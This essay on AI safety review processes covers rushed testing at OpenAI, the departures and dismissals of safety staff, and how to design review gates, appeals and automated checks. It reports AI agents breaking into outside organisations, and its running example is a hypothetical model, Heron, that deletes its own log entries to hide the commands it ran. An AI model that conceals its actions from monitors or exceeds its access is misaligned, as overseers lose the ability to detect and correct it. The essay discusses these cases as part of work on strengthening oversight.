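OpenAI launched GPT-4o (GPT-4 Omni) in May 2024, when its procedure for testing catastrophic risks was new. Leadership had already set the date. Three people familiar with the matter told the *Washington Post* that members of the safety team felt pressure to speed up the tests to meet it. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which relays the newspaper's report, says the testing took one week. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

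A spokeswoman replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, said that the team had completed all the testing, but on a compressed timeline, and that OpenAI was rethinking its approach. The company did, however, delay the model's voice feature until the autumn because safety tests were still under way.

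These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A team can run every test in a week, but that leaves little time to repeat a test that gives an odd result, and almost none to retrain the model. The party invitations make this worse, because a tester who finds a problem after they go out has to ask for a cancellation, which is much harder than asking to move a date that hasn't been announced.

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned the same month. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that he accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. His complaint covered several years, so one hurried launch cannot explain it.

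### The emails about monitoring

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, according to a *New York Times* story carried by DT Next. The newspaper saw the emails. The two employees said that OpenAI added no further security measures, and that for months it had dismissed similar concerns or acted on them too slowly.

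OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took any security report seriously and had internal channels for safety issues. He also said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some AI development. The *Times* disclosed in the story that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

OpenAI's later replay of the incident through its new monitoring system suggests that better monitoring might have made a difference. But it isn't clear that the two employees were asking for anything like that system.

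Hindsight also makes their case look stronger than it may have looked at the time. Suppose staff send executives 50 such warnings a year and only one precedes a serious incident. Newspapers will write about that one. An executive who dismisses all 50 will be right 49 times, and will probably trust his judgment more each time. This is a good reason to judge such a reply by whether anyone checked the concern, which the executive could have known at the time, as well as by what happened later.

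The two employees may not have been reviewers, and nobody has reported that they used a formal procedure. Even so, an engineer who hears that colleagues raised a problem with the tests and got an answer about the release date might expect a similar answer if she raised a concern.

### Resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at the start of October 2026, after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, which the commentator Zvi quoted at length, he argued that specific rules and new laws would not be enough, because the problem was the company's culture. He wrote that OpenAI was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next".

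Robinson's criticism was therefore mostly about pace rather than one decision that went against him. He wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also wanted new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, and he wanted it in place before anyone builds much more capable systems.

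OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes the company as saying "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI employee Joshua Achiam called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct", and said that practices that had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. Another employee, who posts as roon, defended iterative deployment, the practice of releasing models step by step and learning from what goes wrong. He argued that if models have now become too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned that through iterative deployment.

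Robinson thought that he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the company's speed made this nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Resignations like his weaken a review gate. Suppose eight of the 20 people on a safety team are willing to press an unwelcome finding, and four of them resign. The share willing to press falls from 40% to 25%, and the next override meets less resistance. Managers could mistake this for improved relations.

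Other departures are hard to interpret. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI within about a week in February, for varying reasons. By October, Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* had named two more from Anthropic, Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton, and three from Google DeepMind. We can't tell whether safety staff are leaving unusually often without knowing how many of them these companies employ and how many people normally leave.

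Resignation, or the threat of it, can also influence a company. The best AI researchers are scarce, and some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI investor says chief executives must prioritise safety to keep them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers and other employees also say they helped move OpenAI towards supporting regulation, although the company says its policy positions mainly follow from what it sees in its own technology.

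In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues for more of this pressure, partly because companies fear that their staff will come to see them as the bad guys. He is an advocate, but it is plausible that this fear gives staff influence. The pressure works best when it comes from people the company would struggle to replace, and an engineer like Ines may not be one of them.

### Three dismissals

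On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* report that Hindustan Times published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

The three had warned inside OpenAI about possible new model designs that could make models more capable but leave less written reasoning for monitors to read. In August, Balesni and others drafted a proposal that AI companies agree not to pursue designs that hide this reasoning. Balesni says he discussed the draft with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that, after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it, he shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company.

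On 1 September, The Information published a story about the design of Astra, and OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt on Signal, a private messaging app. A week later, OpenAI fired them. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the story.

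OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that their safety concerns played no part in their dismissal. The use of Signal was unapproved, but it was not the only reason for the dismissal. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, OpenAI's research leaders said that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described publicly, and that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

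ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three connect their dismissal with their safety work and accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests first. They say OpenAI never explained in writing which information they had mishandled. Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT team to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive immediately. OpenAI told the *Journal* that it had no problem with the access itself, which leaves unclear what she had done wrong.

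This was not a straightforward override. OpenAI agrees with the researchers that developers should preserve the ability to monitor their models, and that the whole industry must commit to this. Outsiders also cannot tell which account of the dismissals is right, because the company has not published its evidence. It may have good reasons for this, including the privacy of the people involved.

Colleagues, though, may be affected more by what they can infer than by OpenAI's actual reason. Suppose an outside assessor messages Ines on Signal to ask about Heron's log deletions. In August she might simply have replied, but in October she has to find out whether she may use Signal, whether the company has approved this assessor and whether the logs reveal anything about Heron's design. If nobody can tell her quickly, her safest choice is not to answer. This could happen even if OpenAI's case against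 the three was sound.

### Whether staff trust the internal channels

Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. In an open letter to OpenAI's board members and several of its safety bodies, he, Wang and Balesni wrote that employees no longer knew which activities the company allowed. OpenAI says that debates about safety happen there every day and that it will stay "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

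Similar complaints predated these dismissals. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. He told Fortune (2024) that the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what the company considered appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

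A reporting channel can lose people's trust even when nobody is punished. In September 2026, outside researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, found a flaw that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations on a compromised device. They said their report languished in OpenAI's official programme. It reached the right engineers only after Patrick Wardle, one of the researchers, contacted friends at the company and its head of information security, who all responded well. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid the group $500. Next time, someone in this position would reasonably message friends at OpenAI first, and might give up if they had none.

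This is all testimony, and much of it comes from people in dispute with the company. A survey of current staff would be better evidence, but a company-wide average could hide the problem. Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees, of whom 60 have reported a safety concern in the past year. If 45 of those 60 distrust the reporting channel and everyone else trusts it, trust is 98.5% across the company but 25% among those who have used the channel. Frightened employees may also skip the survey or give the answer they think is safe.

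### The reported rift with management

In November 2026, more than two dozen sources described internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). They said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared executives would choose profits over safety.

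OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that a model can be dangerous even if it stays inside the company, and that it may hold back "even when it costs us", citing its delay in pretraining a recent model. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the employees were unnamed and that executives did not specifically answer the allegation about profits.

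The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* probably oversimplifies these interviews by summarising them as a split between ordinary researchers and executives. Researchers disagreed with one another about whether to keep training, and some senior people share the worries about safety. Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, quoting an essay by his chief executive.

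The fear about profits is also mainly about future decisions. It may rest on past overrides, but Mills gives no example of a recommendation that executives rejected. If the fear is common, it could reduce cooperation before anyone is overruled, because engineers who expect managers to launch regardless have little reason to put extra work into checking whether a launch is safe.

### What the employee letter shows

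These cases involve few people, many of them safety specialists. By contrast, more than 1,000 AI company employees signed the "pacing the frontier" letter of summer 2026, according to Curi. The *Journal* describes what seems to be the same letter, which Wang signed, as a call for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up.

A thousand signatures are strong evidence against the common assumption about safety reviews that, as a rule, technical staff want to build and only managers or regulators hold them back. To tell what most staff think, we would also need to know how many people could have signed. A thousand names would be 5% of 20,000 employees, or 20% of 5,000.

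Signatures are even weaker evidence about daily cooperation. An engineer might most want every developer to slow down, but prefer that none do if the alternative is her own company slowing down alone. She could then, without contradicting herself, sign the letter and argue bitterly against a review that delays only her model.

Signing the letter is also very different from the cooperation a review gate needs. People sign once, along with many others, while Ines has to decide alone on a Tuesday afternoon whether to report three odd runs that may turn out to be a bug. A company could check how its signatories behave by looking at how early their teams submit evidence and how often they volunteer a result that no form requires.

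### The launch that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because of security concerns that its researchers had raised. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that the model had failed the company's safety tests. This is the clearest public case at OpenAI in which staff concerns stopped a planned launch. It isn't known whether the researchers had formal authority to block the release or persuaded someone who did.

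The dismissals came three days later, and Robinson resigned the same week. Within a few days, OpenAI employees therefore had evidence both that raising a concern was worthwhile and that it was not.

A simple calculation shows how much of a reviewer's trust a company might regain by accepting one recommendation after several overrides. Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that his company takes safety reviews seriously or that launch dates usually win. He expects a serious company to accept 60% of his recommendations to delay, and the other kind to accept 10%. After one override, his estimate of the chance that the company is serious falls from 50% to about 31% (0.4/(0.4 + 0.9)). After three overrides in a row, it is about 8%. If the company then accepts his fourth recommendation, his estimate rises only to about 35%.

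Even that may be too generous for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI shelved the model after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, while the press and politicians were watching closely. A company that put launch dates first might well have shelved it too. If such a company had a 40% chance of doing so in those conditions, and a serious company had a 90% chance, the reviewer's estimate would rise only from 8% to about 16%. To persuade him, OpenAI would probably need to accept a delay when nobody outside the company was paying attention.

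By 19 November, less than eight weeks later, OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi in *AI #195*. The researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra are well placed to know whether OpenAI fixed the problems they had found. If it did, they have a good reason to speak up about the next model. If it mostly waited for attention to fade, they will have learned that even a successful objection delays a release by only a few weeks.

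## Reviewing early and in proportion to risk

Many disputes over safety reviews are partly about timing, as with OpenAI's hurried tests of GPT-4o. A company can avoid some of them by reviewing work while the team can still change it easily, and by spending most of its reviewers' time on the work that could do the most harm.

Four design choices can help, and a company can combine them.

| Design | What goes in | Who acts | What comes out | How it fails |
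|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review at the planning stage | A short account of the planned work, its risks and the proposed safeguards | The team writes it, and reviewers question it before the company commits money or computing power | An agreed plan with specific safeguards | The plan changes later and nobody tells the reviewers |
| Risk tiers | Facts about the work, such as which tools the model can use | The team or a screener sorts the work by risk | Quick approval for low-risk work and a full review for the rest | Dangerous work ends up in the low tier |
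| Automated checks | Code, test results and logs | Software runs the checks whenever the team changes something | A pass, a warning or a block, often within minutes | The checks miss problems that nobody anticipated |
| Embedded reviewers | The team's meetings, raw results and informal worries | A reviewer who works alongside the team | Advice during the work and early warnings to the central safety team | The team ignores the reviewer, or the reviewer starts to think like the team |

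### Review before the work starts

Stanford University has run a planning-stage review of AI research since 2020. University ethics boards usually consider only the people who take part in a study, so Stanford created the Ethics and Society Review to consider harm to everyone else. One of the university's AI institutes does not release a grant until the researchers have completed this review.

*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes how the review worked in its first year. Researchers wrote a statement, often about a page long, on who their project might harm and which design decisions would reduce that harm. Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers began asking for specific safeguards. After the institute chose the proposals it wanted to fund, at least two academics from different fields read each one and scored their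 concern from 1 to 5. The panel then met to discuss the most worrying cases.

The panel could recommend against a grant, but the institute made the final decision. The review was advisory, but it was part of a process that could block funding, so researchers couldn't get their money by ignoring the panel.

In that first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a further response on all six large grants and 10 of the 35 small ones, 16 proposals in total (39%). One large project planned to build AI tutors and train them to keep students engaged. The panel pointed out that a tutor could score well by concentrating on the students who were least likely to drop out anyway. The researchers promised to work with experts in educational equity throughout the project, and the panel approved it. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals.

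The researchers mostly liked the process. Of the 35 who led small projects, 23 answered a survey, and all of them were willing to submit another project. However, 37% of those whose proposals had passed without a further response would do so only if required. Overall, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. Only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a specific change, though six others expected changes later because their projects were at an early stage. One team was considering making privacy its main research question. Another researcher said the panel's comments might have changed the project if they had come before the relevant data was collected.

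These results probably make the review look somewhat better than it was. The people who ran it also wrote the evaluation, although outside researchers conducted the interviews. A few participants had applied for the grant partly because of the review, and nobody had measured their attitudes beforehand. The evaluation also couldn't show whether the projects did less harm.

By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million of research funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Its organisers argue that the review must be mandatory, because a voluntary one mainly attracts people who already care about the risks.

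An AI developer could require a similar review when teams request computing power, which every large training run needs. Suppose the central safety team had asked Ines's team, before Heron's training began, how anyone would notice if the model hid its own commands. Ines's team might then have stored the log where Heron couldn't edit it, which would probably have taken an engineer an afternoon. If the question came up two days before launch, addressing it could take two weeks.

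Reviewing everything this early is harder in a company with many small projects. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people from 13 companies who knew how their employers set priorities for responsible AI. One, at a large financial company, described thousands of teams working on thousands of models, about 80% of which were experiments that never reached a user. Most early reviews there would therefore be of such experiments.

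### Less review for less risky work

Risk tiers are the usual answer to this problem. Suppose a company plans 1,000 projects a year, of which 200 will launch, and a full review takes ten hours. Reviewing every project at the start would take 10,000 hours. Reviewing only those that launch would take 2,000, but by then changes would be harder to make. If the company screens every plan for 20 minutes and fully reviews the riskiest 100 at the start, it needs about 1,330 hours.

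Teams with low-risk work gain the most time. Other teams benefit too, because even a modest cut in review requests can shorten a busy queue a lot.

The main weakness of tiers is that the team deciding whether a project is low risk is often the one that wants to avoid a full review. A team may also make an honest mistake in classifying its work. Bernstein and colleagues found that panellists raised new issues on 26 of the 35 small Stanford projects, including 18 of the 25 that they passed without asking for a further response. The researchers had missed these issues even though they knew a panel would read their statements. Most of the issues can't have seemed very serious to the panel, but this is still a poor record for self-assessment.

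One safeguard is a quick second look by someone else. The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme asked applicants for research grants to complete an ethics checklist. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how the European Research Council, one of the programme's funders, then reviewed the proposals. Its staff generally checked those that raised no immediate issues to see whether they needed a full screening, so applicants who declared no problems didn't automatically escape scrutiny. At least two outside experts carried out each full screening, and the most serious or complex cases could go on to a deeper assessment. Stanford's organisers proposed a similar first check by staff or junior researchers, and estimated that it could halve the number of proposals that professors had to read.

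Another safeguard is to audit some low-risk work at random, though this is better at catching common mistakes than rare ones. Suppose teams label 900 changes a year as low risk, but five of them could cause severe harm. If reviewers audit 45 of the 900, they have only about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95^5) of picking at least one of the five. If teams had instead mislabeled 30% of the changes, the same audit would find about 14 errors, enough to show the company that it had a problem.

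For severe risks, it is probably better to base the tier on facts that require little judgment from the team, such as whether the model can run code. OpenAI's monitoring rule, which depends on a model's capability and its use of tools, already works roughly like this. But a team can be wrong even about a simple fact. If a researcher had been asked before the DNS failure in September 2026 whether that training run could reach the live internet, they would presumably have said no in good faith.

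### What surveys of software companies found

Many companies that don't build AI models require someone outside the team to approve software changes. The approver may be a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee that considers proposed changes. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme that Google acquired in 2018, has surveyed technology workers about such approvals for years.

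The same year, the book *Accelerate* reported from these surveys that organisations using external approval took longer to deliver changes, released them less often and recovered more slowly from failures. Their change fail rate, the share of changes that cause problems once in use, was no lower. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the book's conclusion that external approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all".

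DORA's later work suggests that this happens because teams save up their changes when approval is slow and release them in larger batches, so more can go wrong at once. DORA (2019) recommends replacing heavy external approval with peer review, in which a colleague examines each change during development. Automated tests then catch many of the remaining errors, and software can flag high-risk changes early so that people give them more attention. Teams also did better when they clearly understood how to get a change approved, even if the process stayed the same.

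These are correlations, and the cause could partly run the other way. DORA notes that organisations often respond to unstable systems by adding approvals, so some companies in the surveys may have had approval boards because their software kept failing. The boards could then have helped a little and still looked useless.

The surveys are also a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes a year and 500 of them fail, one of them catastrophically. A board that prevented only the catastrophe would lower the change fail rate from 5% to 4.99%, which no survey would detect. A company can also undo most faulty software changes by restoring an earlier version, but that wouldn't undo a break-in at another organisation.

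The survey results are mainly evidence against sending every routine change to a distant committee, not against central review itself. DORA still wants senior people to make the decision when a company has to weigh an earlier launch against a risk to the business, much like the decision at a release gate. A reader's notes on the book, in *Chapter 7*, add that requiring external approval only for high-risk changes had no significant link with performance. This is second-hand, but it fits the argument for tiers.

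Ines's team could therefore have software compare the commands Heron ran in each test with those in its log, and send any mismatch to both the team and the reviewers. Cooperation would then depend less on Ines's courage, because she wouldn't have to decide whether to mention three odd runs. She would still have to report oddities that the software didn't check for.

The easiest time to add such a check is when the team is already changing something related. One of Wang and colleagues' participants had added a responsible AI improvement during a move to new hardware. Another thought that a team already cleaning up its data might as well check it for fairness too.

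### Rules that help and rules that only compel

Engineers can resent an automated check as much as a committee. *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (1996), by the organisation researchers Paul Adler and Bryan Borys, distinguishes enabling rules, which help people do their work well, from coercive rules, which are meant only to force compliance. It argues that people often resent the type of rule rather than the number of rules.

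They described four features of an enabling procedure. Its users can fix it when it breaks down, understand how it works and why it exists, see how it fits into the wider organisation, and adapt it to the situation.

Suppose Heron's log check stops a release and displays only "Failed: policy 14". Ines can't tell which run caused the failure, whether the check is faulty or whom to ask. She will probably run it again and hope it passes.

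An enabling version of the check could be just as mandatory. It would show Ines the deleted lines beside the command that deleted them, explain in two sentences why missing log entries matter, and tell her who else receives the result and what they will do with it. If she thinks an ordinary clean-up program deleted the lines, she could say so and carry on testing, but a reviewer would have to agree before release. She could also propose a correction to the check, which would benefit her colleagues if the safety team accepted it. Ines might then run the check on her own initiative a month before launch, because it helps her find bugs.

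Two of the Stanford researchers described something close to this distinction. The panel had asked one, who studied sea levels, how the project would share its findings with nearby Indigenous communities. The researcher explained why being near an ice sheet didn't matter in the way the panel assumed, and the panel accepted this. If it had insisted on an answer, the researcher said, the team would have been "servicing a bureaucratic process as opposed to engaging with a responsive person". The other, an engineering researcher who had been through several rounds, felt the last one was "busy work" because the questions were never going to change the research. Both had gone through the same procedure, so whether a rule enables people or merely compels them can vary from person to person.

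If Heron's developers can see exactly how the log check works, they can train Heron to pass it, perhaps without meaning to. A central safety team may therefore need to keep some of its tests secret. It can still explain what the tests are for and, after a failure, show the developers enough of the evidence to fix the underlying problem.

### Reviewers who work alongside the team

An embedded reviewer can respond before anyone fills in a form. Ines could mention the three odd runs over lunch, and the reviewer could look at the raw logs that afternoon. The team has little paperwork to do, but the company needs a skilled reviewer for every team it covers this way, so embedding suits a few dangerous projects better than many small ones.

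A participant in Wang and colleagues' study, who worked at a large manufacturer, described this sort of relationship: "We try not to be a gate. We try to be a steering wheel." Reviewers in this position have to bargain. The same participant offered less compliance paperwork to teams that could show they were taking responsible AI seriously, and used more paperwork to put pressure on the rest. This is clever because engineers detest paperwork, but engineers can also see from it that the company can do without the forms, which may make them less careful with the ones that remain.

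A reviewer at a social media company used "time-boxes", in which a team agreed to delay its launch by a fixed number of weeks and to show during that time that it was working on the problem. Teams accepted this more readily because they knew when the delay would end. However, the reviewer found it hard to enforce effort, and effort that doesn't fix the problem doesn't protect users. For a severe risk, it is safer to set a date by which reviewers must decide than to promise a launch date.

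Close support does not guarantee cooperation. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed about 22 hours of meetings at one technology organisation. Its governance staff coached data scientists, prepared training material and held one-to-one working sessions, but the data scientists still did the minimum. One team filled in its risk assessment afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked another data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

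The researchers studied a single organisation and observed mainly meetings, so they may have missed more thoughtful conversations elsewhere. But the case suggests that putting a helpful reviewer next to an engineer achieves little if the engineer thinks the subject has nothing to do with her.

### Persuading people that the review applies to them

Nahar and colleagues then tested a way to change engineers' minds. They recruited 29 practitioners, most of whom were not already keen on responsible AI, and asked each to look for possible harms from their own project. Everyone completed one task without help. In a second task, some read ordinary AI-written stories about harm from a system like theirs. The others read "sticky stories", which the researchers designed to be concrete, severe and surprising.

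In one such story, software that scheduled lift repairs learned that hardly anyone used the accessible lift, so it kept delaying that lift's maintenance. The lift eventually broke down and trapped the disabled employee who relied on it. An engineer who thinks of AI harm only as racial bias in hiring might never have considered this.

People who read ordinary stories spent an average of 7.5 minutes on their first task and 8.3 on their second. Those who read sticky stories went from 5.4 minutes to 16.6. They also identified an average of 1.4 new categories of harm, compared with 0.3 in the other group. One participant, who had at first dismissed responsible AI, admitted that some of what he had considered mere tool problems might belong to it.

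Spending more time and listing more categories of harm don't necessarily mean better judgment, because extra minutes can reflect confusion and the researchers counted the harms people listed without measuring whether they were likely. Only nine people answered a follow-up survey two months later, too few to show whether the effect lasted. A vivid story could also draw attention to a dramatic but improbable danger and away from a dull one.

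A frontier laboratory has less need for invented stories because several developers' own models broke into other organisations in 2026. A reviewer could show Ines's team how one of those incidents began and ask what the same behaviour would look like in Heron's logs. This exercise adds roughly 11 minutes, which seems justified for a model that runs code, but the team would soon lose patience if it were repeated for every minor update.

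### Meta's automated reviews

In 2025, Meta planned to combine two of these designs, risk tiers and automation. Until then, people had carried out almost all of its privacy and integrity reviews, which examined new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks such as harm to children or the spread of misleading content. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), published by the American broadcaster NPR, reported that, according to internal documents, the company planned to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. Fortune (2025) also reported this figure.

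According to TipRanks's summary of NPR's story, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and receive an "instant decision". The decision would list the risks the AI system had identified and the requirements the team had to meet before launch. Meta said it wanted to streamline decisions. A team with a harmless change is better off getting an answer in seconds than waiting in a queue.

According to WFDD's copy of the story, current and former Meta employees feared that the company would let AI make difficult judgments about real-world harm, in areas including AI safety and risks to young people. In WBHM's longer version, the AI system would handle most approvals of changes such as critical updates to Meta's algorithms and new safety features.

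Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that people would still handle new and complex issues. The Decoder also quotes Meta as saying that large language models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas". Products in the European Union would keep a separate review process, and heise online's *Internal documents* notes that legal requirements are stricter there.

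Both sides may be right about the scope of the system, since a small change to a teenager's account settings can be low risk even though the subject is sensitive. If 900 of every 1,000 assessments are routine, the same reviewers could spend ten times as long on each of the other 100. That benefit disappears if the company also cuts the number of reviewers by 90%.

The questionnaire is the weakest part of the design. The AI system assesses the product team's own description of its work, so a mistake or a convenient omission can make a risky change look routine. A human reviewer reading the same form has the same problem, but can at least become suspicious and phone someone. For example, an instant decision based on Heron's release form would have missed the deleted log lines.

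These accounts date from the start of the change, so they describe Meta's plan, not its results. To judge how the system has worked since, outsiders would need to know how often it approved something that a person would have stopped. Meta could measure this by sending a random sample of approved changes to human reviewers without telling them what the system had decided. That sample would probably contain none of the rarest and most serious harms, so Meta would also need to send the reviewers cases in which it had deliberately hidden a known danger.

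## Giving reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal

Early review catches many problems while they are easy to fix, but reviewers will still refuse some requests. A team that has just lost its launch date wants to know why, what would change the answer and whom else it can ask. AI developers' published rules often leave this out. OpenAI's release process, for example, gives a development team no appeal procedure.

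### A procedure for one decision

Suppose Ines's team has retrained Heron and wants to release it. The procedure below would meet most of Leventhal's criteria for a fair process, though every step has a downside for someone.

| Step | What happens to Heron | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria known in advance | Before testing, reviewers write down that Heron must leave its log intact in 1,000 runs | The team from a moving standard, and the reviewers from pressure to explain away a bad result | The team may train for the test, and the criteria may miss a new danger |
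| A date for the answer | Reviewers promise a decision within ten working days of receiving the listed evidence | The team's ability to plan | Spare reviewing capacity, or hurried reviews |
| Correction of factual errors | Ines gets the draft findings and two days to correct them | Accuracy | Two days, and an opening for lobbying |
| Written reasons | Reviewers refuse because two runs have missing log lines, and show her both | The team's chance to fix the real problem | Reviewers' time, and some secrecy about the tests |
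| Conditions for approval | Heron may launch once it cannot edit its log and passes 1,000 new runs | The team from endless new demands | The team may do only what the list requires, and someone has to check it |
| Appeal to someone else | A senior expert who took no part in the refusal decides within five days | The team from one reviewer's mistake | Senior experts' time, and the reversal of some correct refusals |
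| Record of dissent and overrides | If a manager launches anyway, the company files the reviewer's objection and the manager's reasons | The board's ability to spot a pattern | Franker discussion, since people write cautiously for the record |

Even a clear criterion can miss a rare failure. If Heron still deleted log lines in 1.5% of runs, 1,000 runs would almost certainly reveal it. If the rate had fallen to 0.1%, Heron would have about a 37% chance of passing (0.999^1000). The reviewers should say this when they set the criterion, because people will be less willing to hear it after a clean result.

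A promised date is useful only if the reviewers usually keep it. In the shorter queue described earlier, the average decision takes half a week, but the reviewers would have to allow about 2.3 weeks to keep their promise 99% of the time. The company also has to decide what happens when reviewers miss a date. Automatic approval would reward teams for sending more material than the reviewers can read in time, or for sending it when they are busy. It is safer to keep the work stopped and pass the case to someone senior who can assign more reviewers.

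Appeals can let dangerous work through. Suppose reviewers refuse 100 requests, 80 of them rightly, and every team appeals to an expert who judges each case correctly 90% of the time. The expert reverses 18 of the 20 mistaken refusals but also eight of the 80 correct ones, so almost a third of the successful appeals let something dangerous through. Development teams have no reason to appeal approvals, so if only they can appeal, appeals can only make the review more lenient. A company can partly correct this by letting a reviewer, or an engineer like Ines, appeal approvals too.

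The record of overrides helps colleagues tell reasoned ones from reckless ones. If a manager had to write two paragraphs explaining why the two runs didn't matter, the reviewer could at least check that explanation against what happened later.

### What scientists want from ethics committees

Universities have long had a similar review process. An ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board (IRB), must approve a study of human subjects before it begins. Researchers' grants, staff and careers may depend on that approval.

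In 2006, Keith-Spiegel, Koocher and Tabachnick reported a survey in which 886 American scientists rated the importance of 45 features of a review committee. Labude, Shen and colleagues later gave an adapted version to people in Singapore (*Perspectives of Singaporean biomedical researchers and research support staff*, 2020). Three features ranked in the top five in both countries: timely review, a commitment to protecting participants while helping research proceed, and reviewers who keep personal biases out of their decisions.

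The Singapore survey also asked how well each feature described the respondent's actual committee. Both scores run from 1 to 7.

| Feature of the committee | Importance | Actual committee | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews proposals in good time | 6.63 | 3.80 | 2.83 |
| Works with researchers to resolve disagreements | 6.58 | 4.26 | 2.32 |
| Admits its errors and delays and corrects them quickly | 6.50 | 4.11 | 2.39 |
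| Fully explains refusals and required changes | 6.43 | 4.84 | 1.59 |
| Invites researchers to give their position when a concern arises | 6.39 | 4.75 | 1.64 |
| Is open to reversing its earlier decisions | 6.13 | 3.96 | 2.17 |

The surveyed researchers rated timeliness the most important of 45 features, and it also had the widest gap. Willingness to resolve disagreements ranked third in importance and openness to reversal only 32nd, so these researchers would probably rather settle a dispute than win an appeal. But only 71 people finished the survey, and they could rate everything as important without having to choose between features. Only two features scored below 5.

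Reviewers and researchers can disagree about whether an appeal is worth making. Hall, Feske and colleagues, in *Prioritizing initiatives for institutional review board (IRB) quality improvement*, analysed 390 responses about ten ethics committees at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The committees fell furthest short of the ideal on avoiding duplicated forms, acting on time and giving complete reasons for decisions. Committee members thought they were close to ideal in their willingness to reverse a decision, but researchers rated them far from ideal. A central safety team could avoid this misunderstanding by publishing how many appeals it receives and how many succeed.

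Committees can get better at giving reasons and at reconsidering their decisions. In the University of Oregon's *2025 IRB/RCS Survey Results* (2026), respondents rated statements about the review committee from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). The average score for whether the committee gives complete reasons improved from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.7 in 2025. The score for openness to reversing decisions improved from 4.6 to 3.7, which is still only slightly better than the neutral score of 4. The later survey was much smaller, so some of the change may reflect who chose to answer.

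### Whether unfair review encourages evasion

These surveys show what researchers want and how they see their committees, but they don't show that a bad committee makes anyone cheat. *The IRB paradox* (2005), by Keith-Spiegel and Koocher, argues that researchers who think a committee has treated them unjustly may deceive it, and that the committee will rarely notice.

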